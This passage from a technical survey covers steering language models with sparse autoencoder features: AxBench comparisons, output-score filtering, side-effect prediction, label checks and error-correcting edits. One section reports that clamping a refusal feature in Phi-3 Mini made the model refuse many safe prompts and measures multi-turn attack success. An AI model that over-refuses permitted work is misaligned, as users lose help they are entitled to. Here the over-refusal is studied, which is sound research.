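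Claude Opus 5 was careful in other searches. When looking for a cat feature, it found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on sentences about the animal, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate activated at 44.00 and 24.54, so Claude Opus 5 concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

The feature that GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese had a rank score of 4 out of 100 because it activated weakly compared with other features, but it steered slightly better than the expert's feature, scoring 88.8 against 85.0. An agent that could run its own ablations or steering tests might do considerably better, but the benchmark doesn't yet include that condition.

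## Steering generated text with features

Steering means editing a model's activations as it generates text, so that the text takes on a property such as a topic, a tone or a tendency to refuse. The edit usually clamps a feature's activation or adds a multiple of its decoder direction. The hard part is finding a feature and a strength that produce the property while keeping the text otherwise usable.

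### The procedure

1. Collect candidate features. Search Neuronpedia for the concept, or run a few texts that express it and list the features that are active on them.
2. Test what each candidate does to the output on a neutral prompt, which takes one forward pass per feature.
3. Generate text with the surviving features at about ten strengths, from a fraction of the feature's maximum activation to several times that value.
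4. Score each text for the intended property, for whether it still answers the prompt, and for fluency.
5. Choose the strength on one set of prompts and report the scores on another, next to those of the unsteered model and of a plain instruction in the prompt.

The search for a steering feature can start from a single response. O'Brien and colleagues took Phi-3 Mini's refusal to write a manual on making Molotov cocktails and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two of the refusal's tokens. They clamped candidate features to 12 on a sample of 250 questions. Several made refusals more common, and they kept the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

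For the scoring, much recent work follows Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts. A second language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the response is related to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero:

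```
score  =  3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

Two responses by Gemma 2 9B in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments show how the scoring works. With a feature for China clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing. This response was rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 0. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response was rated 2, 2 and 1, so its score was 1.5.

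Few people would want that answer, although its score of 1.5 out of 2 suggests good control. The judge also rates some outputs too low. It gave a concept rating of 0 to a drawing of a house made out of the word "hypertrophy", which came from steering with a feature labelled "training". It is worth reading a few dozen outputs before trusting an average.

### Too little and too much strength

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give a clear example from Gemma 2. They steered with a layer-22 feature that promotes the word "hair", and the model continued the words "She saw" as follows:

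| Strength | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Low | "a woman in the distance, a woman who was dressed in black clothes" |
| Best | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" |
| High | "hair hair hair hair", and so on to the end |

At the low strength, the text was the same as the text generated with a quite different feature, which suggests that neither edit had any effect. The repetition at the high strength is typical. Once the added vector is much longer than the activation, the residual stream is nearly the same at every token, so the model predicts the same word each time.

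Ranked by target word count alone, the last row would come first. Perplexity alone may not reveal the repetition, because a word that has already occurred ten times in a row is easy to predict. Arad and colleagues therefore discard any strength at which the 20-token continuations contain more than three target tokens on average. From the remaining strengths, they choose the one with the highest ratio of target tokens to perplexity.

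In AxBench, increasing the steering strength made responses less relevant to the instruction for every steering method. In later layers, the rating for how well responses expressed the concept mostly kept rising with strength. In earlier layers it rose and then fell, so too much strength there can make a response both less relevant and less expressive of the concept.

### Why a feature that detects a concept may not produce it

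A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction determines how it affects later layers. Training does not require that a feature that responds to a word also make the model output that word.

Steering with a feature from an early layer often makes the model write something other than the words that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues steered with a layer-8 feature that is active on the word "primary". At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school". The edit seems to have made the later layers process the current word as "primary" and predict what usually comes next.

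To separate these roles, Arad and colleagues start from the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the final matrix that produces the logits. Applied to a feature's decoder direction (after the last normalisation step), it gives the tokens that the feature would promote if no later layer intervened. They keep the top 20 and define two scores:

```
input score   =  share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among the 20
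P             =  (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability     for the best of the 20
output score  =  P with steering − P without steering
```

The output score is computed on the prompt "In my experience," with a steering factor of 10. A token's rank hardly affects the score in practice, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability. The score is therefore close to the probability that the next token is one the feature promotes. The "hair" feature had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, while the "primary" feature had an output score of 0.000005 and an input score of 0.82.

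The following code computes a slightly simplified version, without the rank and the baseline, and then generates text with the same edit:

```python
d = sae.W_dec[i]
lens = model.ln_final(d[None, None]) @ model.W_U
top = lens[0, 0].topk(20).indices          # tokens the feature promotes

def add(x, hook, a):
    x[:, 1:] = x[:, 1:] + a * d
    return x

edit = [(name, partial(add, a=strength))]
tokens = model.to_tokens("In my experience,")
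p = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=edit)[0, -1].softmax(-1)
score = p[top].max()

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=edit):
    out = model.generate(tokens, max_new_tokens=60, use_past_kv_cache=False)
```

Turning off the key-value cache slows generation down but lets this hook edit the generated tokens too.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Without selection, steered continuations contained 0.5 to 0.6 target tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4, whereas removing the same number of features at random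 made no real difference.

Choosing a late layer gives part of this gain without a filter, since unfiltered features there averaged about 0.8. Another part is built into the test, because the output score and the count of target tokens use the same 20 tokens. The filter therefore selects features that are already known to be able to produce the tokens being counted.

Features that score high on both measures are less useful for steering than they look. One feature in layer 18 is active on "contact" and promotes it, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over. Like the "primary" feature, it brings in words that tend to follow the word it is active on.

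The score misses properties that have no characteristic words. A feature for politeness or a cautious tone might change a text greatly without making any one of 20 tokens likely. For such features, generating a few short texts per candidate and rating them is safer.

Researchers still commonly choose features by statistics on their activations, despite the weakness shown by the gradient experiments in the previous section. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. SAEs often split a concept over several features. Features whose directions were close to that of a linear probe for the target behaviour were about equally effective for steering, so a search that keeps only the top scorers can miss good ones.

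### AxBench: prompting beats steering

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which opened a dispute over whether steering with SAE features is worth the trouble. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. The concepts were Neuronpedia's automatic labels for features in the first Gemma Scope. To steer toward a concept, the SAE method used the feature with that label.

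The competing methods were trained on up to 144 synthetic examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose one of 14 strengths using five instructions, then scored the method on five others. They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text, using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

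| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit of activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, best detector among all features | 0.917 | 0.157 |
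| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes seconds to compute and did modestly better than the SAE feature, winning on 59% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. SAEs trailed prompting by more, and that gap was larger in the 9B model, where prompting scored above 1.07 and SAEs below 0.2.

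The last three rows are strong evidence that detecting and steering are different abilities. Using labelled examples to pick the best detector in the SAE raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Neuronpedia's automatic labels come from the texts that activate a feature and tend to describe single words. If a label is wrong, or describes only what the feature detects, the benchmark counts that as a failure to steer.

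### The replies

Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the 9B model and dropped features with low output scores. At a threshold of 0.1, the SAE score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as an improvement of two to three times, measured against the published AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered run scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

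Why did the unfiltered run do so much better than the original? Arad and colleagues suggest the different sample of instructions or the instability of the judge, for which they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The way they averaged may also have contributed. In AxBench, each response gets its own harmonic mean. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean of the averages, which can never give a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose one response has the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction without the concept:

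```
                     concept   instruction   fluency     score
response 1              2           0           2          0
response 2              0           2           2          0
AxBench:             average of the two scores             0
Arad and colleagues: harmonic mean of (1, 1, 2)            1.2
```

Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with other methods' published scores. The filter also removes the hardest concepts from the SAE's average but not from the other methods' averages. Filtering did improve the scores within their own run, but this doesn't establish that SAEs match ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the same two layers.

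In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and labeled a feature with a user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", if the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted that tag well. They required at least 50 posts with the tag and an output score of at least 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and label. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

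| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Layers | 10, 20 and 20, 31 | 20, 31 | 17, 32 |
| Concepts | Neuronpedia labels | the same, minus those filtered out | Stack Exchange tags |
| Choice of feature | the one with the label | output score | match with the tag, then output score |
| Edit | add the direction | add, without the error term | clamp, with the error term |
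| Strength | chosen per concept | chosen per concept | chosen per feature |
| Overall score | per response, then averaged | ratings averaged first | per response, then averaged |

The choice of features and labels explains much of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with the usual Neuronpedia labels in the same set-up. These steered less well, so neither the clamp nor the judge can account for the whole gain. The selected features still steered better than the random ones when both had Neuronpedia labels, so the selection helps even when the labels come from the same source.

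Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose a strength for each concept, so strength is not the explanation. The SAEs' sparsity also seems to matter little. In the main test, SAEs with more active features per token (higher L0) steered about as well as the very sparse ones, which had about 10. More surprisingly, leaving out the output score made steering only modestly worse. Perhaps a feature that tracks a broad topic over a whole post is already likely to affect what the model writes about, unlike one that responds to a single word.

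Easier concepts explain some of the rest. Popular tags are simple topics such as "baseball", and prompting also scored higher with them than with Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reran the prompting baseline on the new concepts but took the LoRA scores from AxBench, so the adapters in their comparison were trained on a different and probably harder list. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new concepts.

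The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, and nobody has explained why, so it is unclear how far the result extends. The replies do show that a carefully chosen feature can steer Gemma 2 9B much better than the average labelled feature in AxBench, but none of them found that SAE steering works better than an instruction in the prompt.

### What refusal steering cost Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues (2024) provided an early example of steering for safety, on a model that is old and small by current standards. Their results are still useful because they measured the benefit and several kinds of unwanted side effects in the same experiment, and compared both with the results of instructing the model, in a system prompt, to consider safety before answering.

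| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The first two columns are from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised. Clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and of safe prompts by 35, so the model mostly refused more of everything and did not get better at telling the two apart. The system prompt also raised both refusal rates, by 11 and 12 points, but it left the benchmark scores almost unchanged and stopped more multi-turn attacks than even the stronger clamp.

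The comparison reversed on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process. The model refused 55% of these prompts with the system prompt, 36% with the clamp at 10, and 22% with neither.

Constantly clamping a feature is a poor way to make a model refuse requests, since the clamp acts on every prompt, including those with nothing to refuse. Clamping the feature only when a separate detector flags the prompt would avoid most of the side effects on ordinary questions, but the result would then also depend on the detector.

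### Predicting side effects before steering

Running a set of benchmarks for every candidate feature is expensive. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether cheap statistics can rule out bad candidates in advance. He took 300 features in each of four models, added each feature's decoder direction once at the last token of many short Wikipedia passages, and measured two things:

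```
stability   =  average of |cos(change in logits, mean change in logits)|
collateral  =  later features that change by more than 0.05 / size of the change in logits
```

Stability is high if the edit has the same kind of effect in every passage. Collateral is high if the edit disturbs many features of an SAE at a later layer relative to its effect on the output.

The predictors can be computed without steering the model. They include how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of its neighbours, how often other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction acts on the logits through the final matrix. A regression on these statistics predicted the number of features that steering disturbed, with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best single predictor varied by model. It was the closeness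 of neighbouring decoder directions in GPT-2 Small and the direct effect on the logits in Llama.

Duan then ranked features that the regression had not seen and compared those it predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy, on new passages:

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
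| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Screening features by their statistics works, but the gains are small except for collateral in Llama, where the clean features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect. The low stability in the two larger models may matter more in practice. Stability was around 0.2 in both groups, so the same edit changed the logits quite differently from one passage to the next, and screening did not improve this.

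These edits were also far weaker than the ones people use to steer. Adding one unit at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B produces an edit whose length is less than 1% of the average activation's. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral already weakened when Duan doubled the strength to 2. He did not generate any text, so we don't yet know whether a feature that looks clean in this test keeps a steered essay on topic. For now, the statistics are best used to shorten a list of candidates before testing them at full strength.

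### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

Basu and colleagues' study of medical urgency is often relevant to anyone hoping to fix a model's errors by turning up the right features. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages. Of these cases, 144 described a hazard, and by their count the model recognised 65 of them. A linear probe on its layer-23 activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, so the activations contained the information needed to tell them apart.

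As described earlier, clamping 20 hazard-related SAE features corrected none of the 79 misses. The probe's high score is weak evidence about those features, because the probe used the whole activation at another layer. The group chose the features using a statistical test of association with hazards, not by their effect on the output, and 3,695 of the 16,384 features passed. An association shared by almost a quarter of an SAE's features is not much help in finding the ones that determine the answer.

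A steering vector did better. Basu and colleagues subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on recognised ones and added the result at layer 23:

| Edit | Misses corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, at once or twice their usual value | 0 | 0 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

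This comparison favours the vector. It acted at a later layer and at up to ten times its basic strength, while the features never went above twice their normal values. The group also built the vector from the same cases they tested it on. They did not finish the random control at strength 10.

The scoring weakens both results. The study used a keyword search to judge whether the model had recognised a hazard, and the search missed answers that told the reader to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the share of recognised hazards from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "misses" were probably correct answers worded differently, with no error for an edit to correct. The study gives good reason not to assume that editing a feature associated with an error will fix the error, but it is weak evidence that editing SAE features can't fix errors.

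Basu and colleagues propose that later layers compensated for the edit. Comparing later-layer activations with and without the edit would show whether its effect fades.

### Steering vectors from contrasting prompts

In its simplest form, a contrast vector is the activation on one prompt minus the activation on another, so computing it doesn't require an SAE. Conmy and Nanda started from a known example in GPT-2 XL, the "Anger" activation minus the "Calm" activation before layer 20. Adding this vector makes the model continue "I think you're" with insults. When they encoded the "Anger" activation with their SAE, the strongest feature was one for anger, which accounted for 16% of the summed feature activations.

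Adding only that feature worked better than adding the whole vector. Conmy and Nanda varied the strength of each and measured how many continuations contained angry words and how much the edit raised the model's loss on ordinary text. For the same increase in loss, adding the feature produced more continuations with angry words. A plausible reason is that the vector, as the difference between two single prompts, also contains whatever else distinguishes them, such as their spelling, and the feature leaves that out.

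Conmy and Nanda's second example, a vector for weddings, did not work as well. The vector came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The replacement they built from the features that seemed relevant was much worse than the original. Some of the features that mattered were active on the last tokens of the negative prompt, and subtracting them made a large difference for reasons they could not explain.

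The SAE was still useful for cleaning the vector. Two of the features in the difference responded to spaces, which had been used to pad the shorter prompt. Removing those two directions from the original vector improved it and got rid of the double spaces in the output. This use is easy to recommend because anything the SAE fails to capture stays in the vector.

However, a vector from a single pair of prompts is a weak baseline. AxBench averages over 72 texts on each side, which cancels most accidental differences, and its vector beat the labelled SAE feature. The two results are consistent if a clean feature works better than a noisy vector, and a well-averaged vector works better than a feature with a doubtful label. No one has yet compared a carefully selected feature with a well-averaged vector on the same concepts, using the same judge and averaging method.

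The choice between the methods depends mostly on what the user already has:

| Method | Requires | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | a model that follows instructions | topics, styles and most practical uses |
| Fine-tuning, such as LoRA | examples of the desired text | a lasting change to one behaviour |
| Trained vector, such as ReFT-r1 | labelled examples and some training | strong control with one small vector |
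| Contrast vector | two sets of contrasting texts | behaviours that no single feature covers, and models without an SAE |
| SAE feature | a pretrained SAE | trying many concepts without examples, and seeing which part of the activation an edit changes |

Prompting is the place to start for someone who only wants different text. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research. But a base model like GPT-2 XL doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a feature or a contrast vector may be the quickest way to change the topic or tone of its text.

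## What a feature intervention does and does not prove

Texts that strongly activate a feature show when it is active, but they don't show whether the model would write anything different without it. Editing the feature's value tests this directly, because the same model runs on the same prompt with only that value changed, so any change in the output comes from the edit. How much this proves depends on what the researcher claims about the feature.

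### Four claims about a feature

Someone who calls a feature "the Portuguese feature" may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The label fits the inputs | Use the label to predict which new texts activate the feature, including near misses such as Spanish |
| The feature affects the output | Ablate or patch it with the error term in place, and compare with an equally large edit of another feature |
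| The effect matches the label | Write down the expected change before the edit, then check that it occurs and that unrelated outputs stay the same |
| The model itself computes with this feature | Find out what sets the feature and which later components read it, then confirm the account without the SAE |

The last claim, that the feature is a unit of the model's own computation, is much harder to establish than the others. An edit adds a vector to the activation, and later layers respond to that vector whether or not it matches such a unit. Suppose the later layers read only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and the score equals that coordinate. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2 contributes (1.2, 1.6), so ablating it lowers the score by 1.2, even though the model uses the direction (1, 0), which only partly overlaps with the feature's. The IOI study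 of GPT-2 Small went further than most because it checked its account by swapping activations between prompts in the original model.

### Comparing SAE features with known ones

When researchers already know what information a task needs, they can build the right features by hand and compare the SAE's with them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They described each prompt by its indirect object (IO), its subject, and the order of the two names, then computed one supervised feature for each value:

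```
u(IO = Mary)  =  average activation when the IO is Mary − average over all prompts
edited x      =  x − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Mike)
```

The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the activation from a real prompt about Mike. Supervised edits of the indirect object and the order succeeded more than 80% of the time. Edits of the subject were hard to judge because the prediction was often the same without an edit.

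For each prompt, the group searched for a few SAE features to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the target, without assuming that any one feature stood for "Mary". This favours the SAE, because the search can choose different features for every prompt.

| SAE | Trained on | Control over the task |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | IOI prompts | changes the order, and the IO to a small extent, with 2 to 6 features |
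| ReLU | web text | often needs 32 or more features, and may replace nearly the whole reconstruction |
| ReLU, random fixed decoder directions | IOI prompts | about as poor as the web-text SAE |
| Gated and TopK, added in the 2025 version | IOI prompts | competitive with supervised features when changing only 2 |

Many of the features, including those of the web-text SAEs, were easy to interpret, so a good label did not guarantee good control. The group originally concluded that SAE features control the model less well than supervised features. The version published a year later (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) limits this conclusion to the older ReLU SAEs.

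The better result comes from SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, but most researchers download SAEs trained on general text. The 2025 version includes one small test closer to that situation, using TopK SAEs trained on the same children's stories as a 33-million-parameter model. In that test, changing up to eight features did not match the supervised edit.

The comparison also revealed a failure that the group calls feature occlusion. The query vector of one attention head in layer 10, which determines where the head attends, contains both names, and ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The group trained SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels on this vector. The best SAEs had individual features that detected 85% of the IO names reasonably well, but no SAE had such features for more than 10% of the subject names.

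The SAEs seem to miss subject names because the supervised vectors for the IO names are slightly longer. The more of the IO vectors Makelov and colleagues subtracted from the activations, the more subject names the SAEs found. The training loss may explain this. Failing to reconstruct a vector of length 3 adds 9 to the squared error, while failing to reconstruct one of length 2 adds only 4, so an SAE with few active features reduces its loss more by reconstructing the longer vector. Anyone who ablated only the features with clear labels could therefore conclude that the head doesn't use the subject's name, when the SAE had failed to learn it.

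The same SAEs also split the order of the names, a property with only two values, across ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Ablating just one would affect few prompts and make the order look unimportant.

### Benchmark scores based on editing features

Supervised features take a lot of work to build for each task. The SAEBench suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues instead includes several automatic scores based on editing features:

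- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** automates the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses. It ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how far a biased classifier's accuracy on profession recovers.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several classes and ablates the features that matter most to one of them. The score is high if that classifier gets worse and the others don't.
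- **RAVEL** copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

SCR and TPP edit stored activations and apply a classifier to them without running the language model, whereas RAVEL tests the model's output. SCR and TPP can therefore show that a concept is confined to a few features, but not that the model uses those features.

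A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. Across more than 200 SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on all three measures, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other types. This suggested that choosing SAEs by reconstruction alone can favour the wrong ones.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these scores after helping to develop SAEBench. He ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE, changing only the random seed:

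| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 features, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score for a single run of each to tell them apart. Averaging over more runs would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't fix another problem Chanin found. With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, so they would rank a barely trained SAE above one trained for longer. In one comparison, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even with 10 features. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that had learned those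 features better got lower SCR scores when many features were ablated.

He recommends dropping both measures. The case for Matryoshka SAEs then depends more on RAVEL and on tests of how well single features detect concepts. RAVEL is stable, but he couldn't check it against known features because it needs a real language model. The original SHIFT result is unaffected, since it measured the accuracy of one classifier, not which SAE was better.

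### When a label describes the input but not the effect

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength and reading the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one strength is too few. They use a grid of experiments that covers a range of positive and negative strengths, and they repeat the experiment with several features at once and with random directions. They ran the grid on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

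One Qwen feature was most active in answers where the model wrote that it had no personal thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then added multiples of its direction while the model answered eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, with 12 samples per question:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

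At a positive strength, the disclaimer rate did not stay high, and the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This suggests that the feature does not simply cause disclaimers. But much of the text was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. All 96 answers at +500 had passed a standard repetition check, so steering studies that rely on such a check may be counting broken text as a success.

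The Gemma example is cleaner. Steering against a similar feature at −200, about a quarter of the usual length of the residual stream, lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as one would expect from the feature's label. It also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, which one would not expect from the label. The text remained as varied as before.

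Unlike an ablation, an edit like this pushes the model's activation opposite to the feature's direction at tokens where the feature is inactive. The feature never does this on its own, because its activation can't be negative. The result shows that the label is a poor guide to steering, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's role at ordinary values.

It also isn't clear how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and flagged one more candidate, but rejected it after reading the outputs. They don't take this as evidence that the problem is rare, because Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the intervention strengths that changed its style. They also derived the labels from the models' answers to their own prompts, and a broader collection of texts might have led to a better label.

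### Features that predict errors and features that change answers

A feature that is active when a model answers wrongly is a natural target for correction. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested how often such a correction works. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and 4B with Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and eight multiple-choice datasets, and presented the questions in three formats and several answer orders.

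Features at the last prompt token separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. This is well above chance, but a feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to the letter of the right answer or to the prompt format. The group scored every feature on four such artefacts and excluded those in the top fifth on any one. This filter and some further requirements left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. The group chose 55 of these for editing, partly by whether the feature's decoder direction favoured the right answer or the strongest wrong one.

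They then edited one feature at a time by setting it to zero, to its average, or to one of three higher values. The margin in the next table is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

| Tokens edited | Features | Edits | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
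| | random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Answer options | selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| | random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Last prompt token | selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| | random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

Editing the selected features on the question and answer options corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random active features. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the same edits corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong, so they influenced the model's choice without making it more accurate. At the last prompt token, editing the selected features changed the margin less than editing random ones.

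HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting errors, illustrates how little prediction proves. The group's adapted version chooses features by their direct effect on the answer logits and trains a classifier on them. It reached an AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers trained on random features reached 0.761. The HalluSAE features changed the margin about eleven times as much as the group's own selected features, but did not produce a detectably higher rate of corrections. More than 95% of the HalluSAE features failed the test for artefacts. The median HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the group's own features, so the two sets differ in more than how the group chose them.

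Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the selected features reflect competition between answers rather than the cause of the errors. The experiment supports this for single features in two fairly small models. If an error depends on several features together, editing them one at a time would miss the cause.

### Edits outside the model's normal range

A strong edit can put the model in a state that no text would produce, and the output may then reflect general damage. In the steering-grid experiment on Qwen, the strongest edits made the residual stream about one and a half times its normal length.

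Comparing the edit with a random direction that changes the activation's length and angle by about the same amount helps separate these explanations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Llama for a recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing three features together reduced vocabulary variety to 0.30 of its normal level, while random directions of matching size reduced it only to 0.90. The damage therefore depends on which directions the edit uses as well as on its size.

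This control shows that the effect is specific to those directions, but not that the features have the same effect at natural strengths. Patching in a value from another prompt addresses the objection better, because the model produced that value itself. Even then, the feature may be active alongside others it never normally occurs with, so an effect that holds across many pairs of prompts is more convincing than one from a single pair.

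### Other features or the error term may carry the same information

If ablating a feature changes nothing, the model may not need that feature, or it may have the same information elsewhere. Three Qwen features in the steering-grid study, labelled philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder, seem to be an example of the second case. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre instructions intact. Suppressing all three at the same strength produced recipes with the usual headings but invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

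An automatic check found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs. It found them in none of 360 outputs from five other sets of three features, matched for edit size, and in 6 of 2,400 outputs from random directions. So the effect is specific to these three features, or at least to features like them.

Part of the joint edit's effect still comes from its size, since three directions added together make a vector almost twice as long as one. When a single Qwen feature was edited at a size matching the joint edit, 1 of 90 outputs contained the codes, and the uncertainty range for that result meets the range for the joint edit. On Llama, suppressing a single feature at a matching size did about as much damage to the vocabulary as suppressing all three. A fair test of redundancy has to compare the joint edit with a single edit of the same size.

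The error term can be tested separately. Makelov and colleagues replace the activation with its average over the task's prompts plus the error term for the current prompt:

```
passed on  =  average activation + (x − x_hat)
```

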